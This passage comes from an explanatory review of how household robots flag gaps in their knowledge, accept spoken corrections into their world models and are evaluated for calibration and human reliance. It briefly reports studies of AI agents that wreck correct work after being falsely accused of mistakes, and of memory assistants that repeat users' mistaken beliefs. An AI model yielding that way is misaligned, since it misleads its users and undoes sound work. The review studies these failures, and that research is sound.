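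| She can see it on the shelf, where the robot has recorded a bowl | Perhaps that a green mug exists | One place where it is not | That the bowl may be the mug, if she names the shelf |

The hedge is hardly worth the two seconds it takes. The yes/no question takes about four seconds and works well if the owner is at the cupboard and can look inside before she answers. It works less well if she is on her way out and answers from memory.

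The full invitation takes about 12 seconds, which is a long time to listen before every cup of tea. It still mentions the cupboard first, so it might nudge her towards "in there", but she can say "not sure" without feeling that she has failed to answer. If she says only "somewhere else", the robot needs to ask "Where?" No experiment has compared these three sentences, but in the studies by Tellex and Das, people helped more effectively when the robot was specific about the problem or the help it needed.

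The robot also has to check when it has promised to. If the owner says "in there" and gets the white cup again the next day, she has good reason not to answer the next time it asks.

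## Entering a correction in the world model

The owner points at the cupboard left of the sink and says, "It's in there." The planner cannot use a sentence and a pointed finger, so the robot has to turn them into a change to its stored facts. For the green mug this takes seven steps:

1. Identify what she means. "It" is the green mug she has just asked about, and "there" is a cupboard that the robot has stored as, say, cupboard 3.
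2. Find the entry at fault. The robot has no entry for a green mug, and its record for the inside of cupboard 3 reads "never seen".
3. Decide how far the change extends. She has said where one mug is now, but not that all the mugs belong there or that the cupboard holds nothing else.
4. Check it, if the robot's own evidence points the other way or a mistake would do damage.
5. Write it. The robot adds a green mug inside cupboard 3, with the owner as the source and the time at which she spoke.
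6. Confirm it: "I've noted that the green mug is in the cupboard left of the sink."
7. Plan again. The planner now has a mug to fetch and a door to open.

If she had said that the bowl on the shelf was her mug, the robot would have had to change an existing label instead of adding an entry. Published systems handle some of these steps well, but most systems skip the fourth.

### Matching words to stored objects

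In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated most of the sequence on a four-legged Spot robot in a university building. They kept the robot's scene graph in a database and had a language model write the commands that read or change it. A user asked what the robot had recorded, noticed that it had labelled a bag as a bicycle, and pointed out the mistake. The language model wrote a command that changed the label. When the user asked for the bag, the robot fetched it.

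This was one demonstration, and the researchers did not report how often such corrections succeed. They did measure a closely related skill, turning instructions such as "bring me the bag from the lounge" into goals that name the right stored objects. On the graph of that building, which held 65 objects, GPT-4.1 got 65 per cent of the instructions right and Claude Opus 4.1 got 88 per cent. On an outdoor graph with 314 objects, the figures were 56 and 80 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but mistakes of this kind matter more in corrections than in instructions. Fetching the wrong bag wastes one trip, whereas relabelling the wrong bag leaves the original error in place and makes a correct entry wrong.

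A robot is easier to correct if it matches the user's phrase to one object and remembers the match. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the language model matches a phrase such as "the cup by the desk" to one stored object and keeps using that object's identifier until new evidence contradicts the match. If the evidence does not settle which object the user means, the model asks. The user can then say "no, the other one" without describing the cup again.

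An object missing from the graph has no identifier for the software to look up. Ray and colleagues give the example of a missing fire hydrant that stands near a rock the robot knows. To add the hydrant, the software has to work out which part of the map counts as "near the rock". The mug is an easier case because "in the cupboard" names a place the robot has already stored.

### Five kinds of misunderstanding

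Besch and colleagues designed their system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that its user guides one action at a time. The exchange starts with a question such as "Why can't you grasp the apple?", and the robot has to work out which belief of the user's differs from its own. They call such a difference a divergence and sort divergences by whether they concern objects or actions, and by whether they concern general knowledge or the present scene. A fifth kind covers questions that rest on no real difference:

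| What the user believes | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot knows this type of object | She asks it to grasp a toy pineapple, which is not in its database |
| The robot has located this object | She asks about a purple mug, and the robot has found only a green one |
| The robot has this skill | She asks it to cut an apple, which it was never trained to do |
| The robot can use this skill now | She asks it to pour, and it has no record of holding the thermos |
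| The robot cannot do something (it can) | She asks why it can't grasp an apple that it is able to grasp |

To tell these apart, a language model extracts the action and the object from the question and searches the robot's models in four steps:

1. It looks for the type of object in the database. If the type is missing, that is the explanation.
2. It looks for the requested action among those the robot could carry out at once. If the action is there, the robot replies that it can do it after all.
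3. It looks for the particular object in the world model. If the object is missing, the robot says so.
4. It looks for the action among those that an unmet condition is blocking. If it finds the action, it names the condition. Otherwise, it concludes that the robot was never trained to do this.

For the green mug, the search would stop at the third step, and the robot would explain that it has not located one. To say why, the robot would also have to check its record of where it has looked.

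The order of the steps can also produce a wrong answer. In an early trial, the language model treated a "greenish mug" as present in the world model because a green apple was there. A robot that makes this mistake at the second step will tell the user that it can grasp a mug it has never located. Besch and colleagues therefore let the user object to that reply as well.

### A better view or a new entry

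After the robot gives its explanation, the user can accept or contradict it. If she insists that a missing object is there, a vision-language model searches the current camera image for it. If the model finds a match, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view. The ordinary detection software can then recognise the object and store it with a measured position. If there is no match, or moving does not help, the system adds the object based on the user's claim and asks her to drive the gripper towards it to provide its position.

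When a condition is unmet, the system directly overwrites the stored fact. The user says "But the microwave is open!", a language model matches this to a stored fact, and the software replaces "closed" with "open". Any action that was blocked by the closed door becomes available.

Getting a better view is the safer remedy because it gives the robot its own evidence. But if the camera doesn't find the object the user reported, the system adds it anyway, so a mistaken user can still add a nonexistent object to the world model. The system doesn't use the camera to check corrections that overwrite a state such as "closed".

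Neither remedy works well for a mug in a closed cupboard. The camera can't see the mug, so the search for a match fails and the system moves on to adding it. That step needs a position, but the door prevents anyone from driving the gripper to the mug to mark one. A household robot should be able to store "inside cupboard 3" without coordinates. That is enough to plan a trip and open the door, and the camera can then provide the mug's exact position.

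Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded episodes, each with an image, a matching world model and a user's question, and ran each episode three times:

| Task | Episodes | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100 |
| Explain which condition is unmet | 11 | 78.8 |
| Suggest a movement that gives a better view | 16 | 78.1 |

The same vision-language model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it had only the image and general information about the robot. Good explanations therefore depended on access to the robot's stored beliefs.

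Many of the wrong answers about unmet conditions came from odd object names. The robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on this task from 78.8 to 92.4 per cent. A household robot should therefore store objects under names that people use, or it may not match a spoken correction to the right entry.

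These figures come from only 33 answers, from eleven episodes run three times each, so the dictionary improved four or five answers. The researchers wrote the dictionary after inspecting the failures, then reran the same episodes. Each accuracy is the average of two sets of judgements, one by an author and one by the language model that had produced the answers, though the two agreed closely.

None of the three tasks measured overwriting. Besch and colleagues showed it only in a filmed sequence in which they commanded the real robot themselves and corrected it about a mug and a thermos before it grasped each one. They ran no user study, so it is unknown whether wheelchair users would notice a wrong belief, contradict it in words the system can interpret, and find the process worth the effort.

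### Editing by talking and clicking

An earlier system, *SYNERGAI* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), let participants make corrections themselves. It built scene graphs from images of real rooms and gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, four editing tools, which could rename an object, change its attributes, add a spatial relation or delete one. The model distinguished questions from corrections by the user's wording, so users did not have to switch modes.

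The user also saw a three-dimensional reconstruction of the room and could click on anything in it. Clicking lets her identify an object that the robot has mislabeled. If the robot has stored the mug as a bowl, "the green mug" matches nothing, and the user may not know to call it a bowl. After clicking on it, she can say "the marked object is a mug". When the researchers removed clicking, the success rate fell and each correction took more exchanges.

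Ten participants worked on 42 tasks in ten rooms. Each task was a question that the system tended to answer wrongly because of an error about a name, shape, material or spatial relation. The participant had to correct the system until it gave the right answer. Harder tasks involved more objects.

| | Easy (25 tasks) | Hard (17 tasks) | All (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before any help (%) | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
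| Corrected, as judged by participants (%) | 91.2 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| Corrected, as judged by a language model (%) | 72.0 | 47.1 | 61.9 |
| Exchanges per task | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Participants counted many more successes than the language model did. If the model's count was right, people often finished a task wrongly believing they had fixed an error. An owner who believes this will understandably be annoyed when the robot repeats the mistake. If the robot confirmed the correction by saying the new fact aloud, she would have a chance to notice that the error was still there.

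The researchers then asked 27 new questions whose answers depended on the corrected facts. Success rose from 3.7 per cent before the corrections to 45.68 per cent after them, according to the paper's table and abstract (the introduction gives 46.58). When the researchers instead left the graph uncorrected and gave the language model the true facts as extra text, success was only 25.9 per cent. Storing corrections in the graph therefore worked better than supplying the facts as text, even though the participants' edits were imperfect, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

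SYNERGAI could have fixed the mug labelled "bowl" in a couple of exchanges. It would have struggled with the mug in the cupboard, because none of its four tools creates a new object. Clicking also requires the software to have outlined the object correctly. If it has merged the mug and the plate beneath it into one shape, the user can't click on the mug alone.

A person can also edit the stored map as text. In *SENT-Map*, by Rajendran Kathirvel, Chavis and colleagues (2025), an operator walks a robot through a building and stops at useful places, and a vision-language model describes each one in a structured text file. The operator then corrects the file and adds facts that no camera could supply, such as that a mug belongs to Bob. Six language models used the map to plan three fetching tasks. They succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts when given only the names of places, and in every attempt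 when given the checked contents of each place, even with the coffee in an office instead of the kitchen.

Few owners want to edit a text file, and Rajendran Kathirvel and colleagues name the operator's effort as the main limitation. But a person can read through a file and find errors she would never have thought to ask about in conversation.

### Deciding whose belief should change

In all of these systems, the person starts the correction because she already knows the robot is wrong. But often neither side knows at first which of them is mistaken, or even what the other believes. The original theory of model reconciliation allowed changes only to the person's model and assumed that the robot could inspect that model. *On Model Reconciliation* drops that assumption and uses a dialogue instead.

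In each round, the robot sends a proposal, which contains its plan and a list of facts that the person should add to or remove from her model. She has four possible replies:

- She accepts, because the plan is now among the best in her model too.
- Some of the changes do not apply, because she already holds the fact to be added or never held the one to be removed.
- The plan would not work according to her model, and she says why.
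- She has a shorter plan, and she says what it is.

The robot revises the proposal using what each reply reveals about the person's model. In the paper's example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot plans four moves. The person thinks one is enough, so the robot explains that it must be holding B before it can stack it. She then suggests picking B up first, and the robot explains that it can pick B up only when nothing is on top of it. She now agrees, and the dialogue ends because her best plan is as long as the robot's, even though her model still lacks a condition for unstacking blocks.

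The mug's owner would give the fourth reply, which is to open the cupboard and take out the green mug. Her plan includes a fact the robot lacks, but the method, like the original theory, would require her to give up this true belief. The method also assumes that both sides are truthful and communicate perfectly, and it was tested with a program in place of the person.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which either the robot or the person may lack facts. The dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. A language model then infers from her words which of them lacks which fact. If the robot lacks it, the software adds the fact and the robot explains the update. If the person lacks it, the robot tells her the fact and asks her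 to restate it. The process ends when each can predict the other's behaviour closely enough.

Under this scheme, the robot would add the mug to its model. But Moorman and colleagues describe a planned experiment, with tasks such as setting a table for a dinner party, and report no results. The plan also covers only knowledge that is incomplete but correct, which includes the unseen cupboard but not the mislabelled bowl or an owner who misremembers. Having to repeat the robot's words after every correction would also annoy most people. When the owner supplied the fact herself, the robot need only repeat it so that she can object if it misheard.

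### How far to believe a correction

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.10 to "the microwave is open", and its owner says that it is open. She is right about such things 95 per cent of the time, whether the door is open or closed. There are two ways in which she could have come to say this. Either the door is open and she is right, or it is closed and she is mistaken. The robot's new belief is the share of the total that belongs to the first case:

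P(open | she says open) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68

The robot should now treat the door as probably open, with nearly one chance in three that it isn't. Direct overwriting, as in Besch and colleagues' system, would instead store "open" as a fact, which amounts to a probability of 1.

The difference matters when the robot decides what to do next. Suppose it is carrying a bowl of soup to the microwave, with made-up losses of 20 for driving the bowl into a closed door, 5 for refusing to go when the door is open, and 1 for looking at the door. Going ahead then has an expected loss of 0.32 × 20 = 6.4, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.68 × 5 = 3.4, so the robot should look first. If it were carrying nothing and a closed door would only stop it, at a loss of 2, going ahead would have an expected loss of 0.64, which is less than the loss from looking.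 A robot that had overwritten the entry would calculate no risk in either case and would never look.

There is a good argument on the other side, though. The calculation relies on the robot's initial belief, and robots are often surer than they should be. This is how the result depends on both parties:

| Robot's belief that the door is open | Person right 80% of the time | Right 95% | Right 99% |
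|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the robot would reject the owner's correction even if she were standing in front of the open microwave. The same would happen with the mug labelled "bowl" if the detector gave that label a high score in every view. Overwriting avoids this because it ignores the robot's confidence. It also suits the wheelchair arm, whose user sits beside it, can usually see what it is reaching for, and guides each action. For a robot that works alone in another room, it is better to base confidence on measured errors, so that a robot that has misjudged one door in ten does not hold a belief of 0.001.

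*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into a program called GAVA, which treats each correction as a hypothesis and chooses whether to accept it, reject it, inspect the place or ask the speaker again. In one example, a simulated speaker says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, and the program has no evidence either way. Inspecting has the lowest expected loss, 0.10, compared with 0.25 for asking again and 0.50 for either accepting or rejecting. The program therefore goes to the cabinet, finds it closed, opens it and sees a bottle and a plate, and then rejects the claim.

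The program counts an object as absent only after it has inspected the place and obtained a complete list of what is there. When the researchers removed this rule, the program still accepted true corrections but never rejected a false one, because it could find no evidence against it. The program also judges each part of a correction separately, at least in the software tests. If the owner says that the mug is in the cupboard and the kettle is on the stove, the robot can accept the claim about the kettle and go to check on the mug.

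In 308 simulated cases, half of them with false corrections, a version that also used general knowledge of where objects are usually found made 4 wrong decisions, compared with 32 for a rule that had the same knowledge but could only accept or reject corrections. The comparison with a version that could ask the speaker but not look was inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues worked entirely in a text simulation, where opening a cabinet always gives a complete and accurate list and the speaker is a program. At home, presumably far less than half of people's corrections are false, so checking every claim would be less worthwhile.

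Robots that run on language models may also accept corrections too easily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about software agents that damage correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The tests do not involve robots, but a household robot that behaved this way might relabel a correct entry because its owner sounded annoyed.

### When the camera disagrees

Suppose the robot opens the cupboard and sees four plates and no mug. Someone may have taken the mug since the owner spoke, it may be behind the plates, the robot may have opened the wrong cupboard, or the owner may have been mistaken. Cheng's simulation supplies a complete list of what is in the cupboard, but a real camera does not, so the robot should not conclude that she was wrong. It can store what it saw next to what she said and report both: "I looked in the cupboard left of the sink and saw four plates, but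 I couldn't see behind them." She can then tell it to move the plates, or she may remember that the mug is in the dishwasher.

New camera detections can also overwrite a correct label from the owner. Suppose she says that the "bowl" on the shelf is her mug, and the robot changes the label. An hour later it drives past, the handle is still out of sight, and the detector labels the mug "bowl" again. Systems that automatically recheck doubtful objects, such as UQ-DAAAM, could make the same mistake if nothing protects the owner's label. The robot should keep her label until it gets a different kind of evidence, such as a view from the other side that shows no handle.

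### How far a correction extends and how long it lasts

The robot also has to work out what else follows from a correction. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, apply people's feedback about one place to others that look like it. Using images a robot had recorded in an office building, they asked a person whether the software was good at detecting people in a corridor. The person said yes, and the software applied the answer to later corridors without asking again. In a laboratory, where chairs and desks hid people from view, it asked again and the answer was no.

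To decide whether it knows a place, the software turns the image into a list of numbers and computes

P(known) = exp(−d² / s²)

where d is the distance to the most similar place it has already seen. The researchers set s so that a typical pair of related scenes, such as a park and a forest, gives 0.5. At half that distance the result is 0.84, and at twice that distance it is 0.06, so an answer carries over to close matches and hardly at all to anything else.

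Visual similarity helps predict where a detector will fail. If the robot mistook one mug for a bowl because the handle was hidden, it should doubt other "bowls" seen from a similar angle. But visual similarity is a poor guide to where things are. Two cupboard doors on either side of a sink can look identical, and the robot can't infer what is behind one from what the owner says about the other.

A correction can also be applied too narrowly. Chen and colleagues note that SYNERGAI's corrections apply only to the room in which the user made them, so a user who explained what her mug looks like would have to explain it again in the next room. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) uses people's short, specific corrections to expand the skills a robot can use in later tasks. This approach suits advice on how to open a stiff door, which is likely to work on other stiff doors, but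 a statement about where one mug is should apply only to that mug.

The wording often shows how widely a correction applies and how soon it will go out of date:

| What the owner says | What it changes | When to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| "The microwave is open." | The state of one door | After a few minutes, or once someone has used it |
| "The green mug is in the cupboard." | The mug's present position | After the next round of tea |
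| "The green mug lives in the cupboard." | Where to look first | If the robot keeps finding it elsewhere |
| "That's not a bowl, it's my mug." | The label of one object | If a clear new view contradicts it |
| "That mug is Bob's." | Who owns it | When somebody says otherwise |

*A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes the general point that a world model needs continuous correction in changing surroundings. What a person tells the robot can also go out of date. If there is a 20 per cent chance each day that someone moves the mug and doesn't put it back, the owner's report of where it is has a 51 per cent chance of still being right after three days (0.8³) and a 21 per cent chance after a week. The mug's usual place changes much less often. A robot that stores both the report and the usual place can look in the cupboard first on the eighth day without claiming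 that the mug is there.

### Disagreement, records and undoing a change

Most homes have more than one person. If the owner says that the microwave is open and her partner says that it is closed, and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the two reports cancel out and the robot's belief that it is open returns to 0.10. If both say that it is open, and both have looked, the belief rises to about 0.98. If her partner is only repeating what she told him, it should stay at 0.68. A robot that overwrites its belief with each new report simply accepts the last one.

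None of the systems described here has a method for handling people who disagree. The robot should first find out whether they really do. The owner may have seen the mug in the cupboard this morning, and her partner may have put it in the dishwasher after lunch. There may also be two green mugs. Each case needs a different change to the world model, and the robot can tell these cases apart only if it has stored who said what, when they said it, and whether they had seen the mug or were guessing. If the disagreement remains and the robot can easily look for the mug, it should do so.

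The robot can't tell whose mug it is by looking. In the tests of SENT-Map, a language model without ownership tags assumed, for example, that things near Bob's belongings were also his. If two people both claim the mug, the robot can record both claims and ask them to agree on whose it is. Until they do, it should avoid giving the mug away. The household also has to decide whether a guest or a small child may change such entries. A log of who said what is personal information, so people should be able to see what the robot keeps about them and delete it.

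The same record lets the robot undo a change. *On Model Reconciliation* represents each update as a list of facts to add and a list to remove, and a robot that keeps these lists can reverse an update by swapping them. But the restored entry may be out of date. Suppose the owner changed the microwave from "closed" to "open" at nine o'clock and says at noon that she had been looking at the oven. The robot's earlier observation is now more than three hours old, so it should restore "closed" with its original time, or mark the door as unknown, and look again before relying on the entry.

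The robot must also withdraw whatever it concluded from the mistaken fact. If it had inferred from the open microwave that somebody was about to heat something, and so had put off cleaning the counter, it should drop the inference and stop delaying the cleaning. Tracing beliefs to their sources, as the Baxter robot did for its explanations, also shows which beliefs depend on a given statement.

It may be wise to keep the withdrawn statement along with the withdrawal. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines AI assistants that remember earlier conversations and may later repeat a user's mistaken beliefs as if they were true. This happened much less often in every system tested when the user had admitted the mistake in the earlier conversation. When only the assistant had objected, one memory system's rate of agreement with mistaken moral judgements still fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. The assistants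 worked with text, so the result may not carry over to robots, but it suggests that a record reading "she said the microwave was open, then took it back" is more useful than no record.

### What the owner cannot teach by speaking

Besch and colleagues limit recovery to facts about the present scene. If the robot has no thermos in its database, telling it that there is one on the table won't enable it to recognise or grasp the thermos. If it was never trained to cut an apple, nothing the user says will enable it to. Filling either gap usually takes an expert. The robot should say so, or the user may keep rephrasing a correction that the robot cannot use.

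Exact positions are also hard to put into words. "On the shelf, towards the back" is enough for the robot to find the right shelf but not for it to close its gripper around a handle, which is why the wheelchair user drives the arm to the object. An owner could do something similar by holding the mug in front of the camera and turning it to give the robot the view of the handle it lacked.

Some facts cannot be stored in the model. Ray and colleagues give their language model a fixed description of the kinds of things that the graph can contain, and they leave changes to that description for future work. If the description has no category for ownership, the robot cannot record the fact when the owner says "that's Bob's mug." Robots that turn camera images directly into movements are harder to correct because they may have no separate entry for the mug or the cupboard for the owner's sentence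 to change. To accept a correction, such a robot would need a store of facts alongside the network and a way to make the network act on them.

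## Testing whether the signals and corrections work

A robot can accept the owner's correction and still bring the white cup the next day. It may never have mentioned the cupboard, the owner may have misunderstood it or named the wrong place, or the software may have entered her answer under the wrong cupboard. Counting how often the green mug arrives cannot tell these failures apart, so each step needs its own test. In this invented example, 30 of a robot's decisions rest on a real gap:

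| Step | How to test it | Gaps still on course, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot signals the gap | Compare its signals with gaps that the experimenters know about | 18 |
| The signal is true | Check that the gap exists and affected the decision | 18 (and 6 false signals elsewhere) |
| The person understands it | Ask her what the robot does not know | 15 |
| She supplies correct information | Compare her answer with the real kitchen | 12 |
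| The robot stores it correctly | Inspect the world model | 10 |
| The robot does better later | Repeat the task and try new ones | 8 |

Only 8 of the 30 gaps lead to better behaviour. If the robot stored every correct answer properly, the total would rise to about 10. If it signalled all 30 gaps and the later steps worked as well as before, the total would rise to about 13, so this designer should improve the signals first.

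### Missed gaps and false alarms

To count the gaps a robot misses in its own knowledge, experimenters have to know what information it lacks. They can stock the kitchen themselves and keep a complete list of where everything is. For each decision, they can then rerun the planner with that list. If the plan changes, the decision depended on a gap in the robot's knowledge. This method also catches mistaken beliefs, such as when the robot has labelled a mug "bowl".

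Suppose the robot explains 100 decisions, including the 30 that rest on a gap:

| | Rests on a gap | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot signals a gap | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Robot signals nothing | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real gaps that the robot signals, here 18/30 = 60 per cent. Precision is the share of its signals that mark real gaps, here 18/24 = 75 per cent. A robot that attached a signal to every explanation would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent, so neither figure means much alone. Because the sample has only 30 gaps, the robot's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent.

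### Calibration error and the rate of questions

If the robot states its confidence, experimenters can group its statements by that figure and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in group b, and N is the total. Suppose the robot makes 100 statements about where things are. It gets 40 right of the 50 it makes with 90 per cent confidence, 21 of the 30 it makes with 70 per cent confidence, and 6 of the 20 it makes with 50 per cent confidence. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10, 0 and 20 percentage points in the three groups, so E = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 points.

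A low calibration error does not make the figures useful. This robot was right 67 times in all. If it had said "67 per cent" every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the figures would not have helped its owner decide which statements to check.

The question rate is the share of tasks in which the robot asks at least one question. Counting by task matters because asking at one step in eight can interrupt most tasks, as in the grid missions of Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros. Experimenters should also count how many answers changed what the robot did, since the other questions interrupted someone needlessly.

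### Testing what people understand and what they tell the robot

After the robot has explained the white cup, experimenters can ask the listener, "Has the robot looked in the cupboard left of the sink?" and "What would you do to find the green mug?" Someone who replies that the robot looked and found nothing has mistaken "the robot has not looked there" for "the mug is not there." Another group should answer the second question without hearing the explanation, because some people would open the cupboard anyway. Asking listeners whether the explanation was clear is not enough, because people can misread a sentence and still find it clear.

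To test the answers people give, experimenters have to control what participants know. They could show a third of the participants where the mug is, another third where it stood before someone moved it, and the rest nothing. The first group should name the place, the second should say where and when they last saw the mug, and the third should say that they don't know. If many in the third group name a place, the robot's question is prompting guesses.

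Correction success is the share of attempted corrections that fix the faulty entry without making a correct entry wrong. Experimenters should check this in the world model, because users of SYNERGAI often thought they had fixed an error when they had not.

Transfer is the improvement on new tasks that depend on a corrected fact. Suppose an uncorrected robot completes 4 of 20 such tasks, for example laying the table with the green mug, and a corrected one completes 12. Transfer is then 40 percentage points. Both robots should also attempt 20 tasks unrelated to the corrections. If the uncorrected robot completes 18 of these and the corrected one completes 15, the corrected robot may be applying the corrections too widely, perhaps by looking for every mug in the green mug's cupboard.

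### Following the robot less and judging it better

The next test is whether the signals help people decide when to follow the robot. Following the robot means accepting its decision, as the owner does if she takes the white cup and gives up on the green mug. Suppose two groups each judge the 100 decisions described above, and assume that the 30 that rest on a gap are faulty and the other 70 are sound. One group has a silent robot, which never mentions a gap, and the other has the robot that gives 24 signals.

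| | Silent robot | Robot with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions followed, of 70 | 66 | 63 |
| Faulty decisions followed, of 30 | 24 | 6 |
| All decisions followed, of 100 | 90 | 69 |
| Decisions judged correctly, of 100 | 66 + 6 = 72 | 63 + 24 = 87 |

People with the signalling robot follow 18 fewer faulty decisions and reject three more sound ones, so they follow the robot 21 fewer times and judge 15 more decisions correctly. The signals are worth having unless rejecting a sound decision does more than six times as much harm as following a faulty one. In a kitchen, rejecting a sound decision usually means that someone looks in a cupboard unnecessarily.

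The totals do not show how the signals helped. Only 18 faulty decisions came with a signal, but people rejected 24 faulty decisions, so they rejected at least six that the robot had not flagged. They may have recognized these faults themselves, as the silent robot's users did with six faulty decisions, or hearing about some gaps may have made them more watchful. If they had rejected every flagged decision and treated the rest as the silent robot's users did, they would have judged about 81 decisions correctly. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for decisions with and without a signal.

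### How a trust questionnaire can favour the wrong robot

Suppose that both groups rate their trust from 1 to 7, and people give higher ratings to a robot they follow more often. The silent robot might score 5.9 and the signalling robot 5.2. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would choose the silent robot, even though its users make 28 wrong judgements and the signalling robot's users make 13.

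Ratings can also rise without a matching improvement in results. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve two puzzles with Misty, a small social robot. One version of the robot gave plain answers to questions, while the other also offered encouragement and help. Among the 24 people in the main analysis, average trust on a 100-point scale was 39 with the plain version and 67 with the encouraging one. On a second scale, the averages were 59 and 77. Puzzle accuracy did not differ significantly, at 60 and 66 per cent.

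With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. In the puzzle that required the robot's help, 3 of 10 people with the plain version found the answer, compared with 9 of 14 with the encouraging one. Still, overall accuracy differed by only six points, which nobody could have inferred from the 28-point gap in trust. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, make the general point that trust also depends on the person and the situation, so trust and a robot's trustworthiness cannot serve as measures of each other.

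A trust rating can't replace a count of correct judgements, but it is still worth collecting because an owner who dislikes the robot may stop using it, however good its signals are.

### Measuring reliance before and after the robot speaks

Even that count has a weakness, because a person may agree with the robot by coincidence. If the owner had already decided that the mug was broken, her acceptance of the white cup has nothing to do with what the robot said. Researchers deal with this by asking people for an answer before the advice and again after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, 20 of which used this method.

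With two answers, experimenters can calculate several measures. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match the advice. For answers on a scale, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far she moves towards it. If she puts the chance that the mug is in the kitchen at 80 per cent, the robot says 40 and she settles on 60, she has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether she was right to move. Two others do:

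- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a robot is right 20 times when a user is wrong, and she switches to its answer 16 times. Her relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. The robot is also wrong 15 times when she is right, and she keeps her answer 9 times, so her relative self-reliance is 60 per cent. She is better at taking good advice than at resisting bad advice. An explanation may improve only one of these measures. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. Signalling a gap in the robot's knowledge should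 mainly improve relative self-reliance, because it gives people a reason to reject a faulty decision.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the robot are both wrong, but the robot's signal helps the person find the right answer. Suppose the owner thinks the mug is in the dishwasher, and the robot has concluded that there is no mug. The robot mentions the cupboard it has never seen inside, and she opens it and finds the mug. Relative AI reliance doesn't count this because the robot's conclusion was wrong, and relative self-reliance doesn't count it because hers was wrong too. Experimenters who test signals about gaps in a robot's knowledge should count such cases separately, since this is one of the main ways a signal can help.

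Studies can also go wrong by measuring only one kind of mistake. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 experiments measured over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, but only 8 measured under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. If a robot frightened people into rejecting everything, they would never over-rely on it, but they would judge only the 30 faulty decisions correctly.

Asking participants for an answer first may make them think harder than they would at home, where people don't write down a guess before asking the robot about a mug. Experimenters should therefore let some participants hear the robot straight away, to see whether the extra step changes the result.

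### Common weaknesses of the experiments

Many experiments on robot explanations use videos or scripted robots. People watching a video, like Hough and Schlangen's students, cannot open the cupboard to check and lose nothing if they wrongly believe the robot. A script gives every participant the same words, which makes groups easier to compare but removes the robot's own mistakes. Heron and Lau's robot ran without a script or a hidden operator, and it did not match "orange hair" in a question about a suspect to the "red hair" in its records. A robot that stores the green mug as turquoise could similarly fail to match a question about the green mug to its record.

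Their study also shows that leaving out failed sessions can change the results. In 5 of the 29 sessions, the speech software could not interpret more than 60 per cent of the exchanges, and Heron and Lau left these sessions out of their main analysis. When they included them, the encouraging robot's estimated advantage in trust fell from about 15 and 13 points on the two scales to about 7 on both, and they could no longer rule out that there was no advantage. Owners will also use the robot on days when it misunderstands them, so studies should report results that include every session.

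Raees and Papangelis count participants' lack of expertise in the task as a limitation in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ordinary people are the right participants for testing a household robot, but they need to know the kitchen. A stranger in a laboratory doesn't know which cupboard holds the mugs, so they can't correct the robot as an owner could. Experimenters could have participants put the crockery away a day before the test, or run the test in participants' homes.

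A single session cannot show whether an owner stops listening after the twentieth signal, or whether a correction still helps a month later. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. A sensible minimum would be three visits: one to make corrections, one a few days later to repeat the tasks, and one after someone has moved things.

Few studies include a robot whose signals are wrong. Without one, it is hard to tell whether people benefit from the information in the signals or just become more cautious when a robot sounds unsure. Conlon and colleagues included random reports, but left them out of their main test of performance. In the invented example, a third group could use a robot that attaches its 24 signals to random decisions. If these signals helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from caution alone. If people rejected every flagged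 decision and otherwise behaved like the silent robot's users, they would judge about 62 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with 72 for the silent robot and 81 for real signals under the same rule.

Finally, the analysis has to allow for each person making many judgements, or a few unusually trusting participants could decide which robot wins.

### What the IEEE 7001 standard requires

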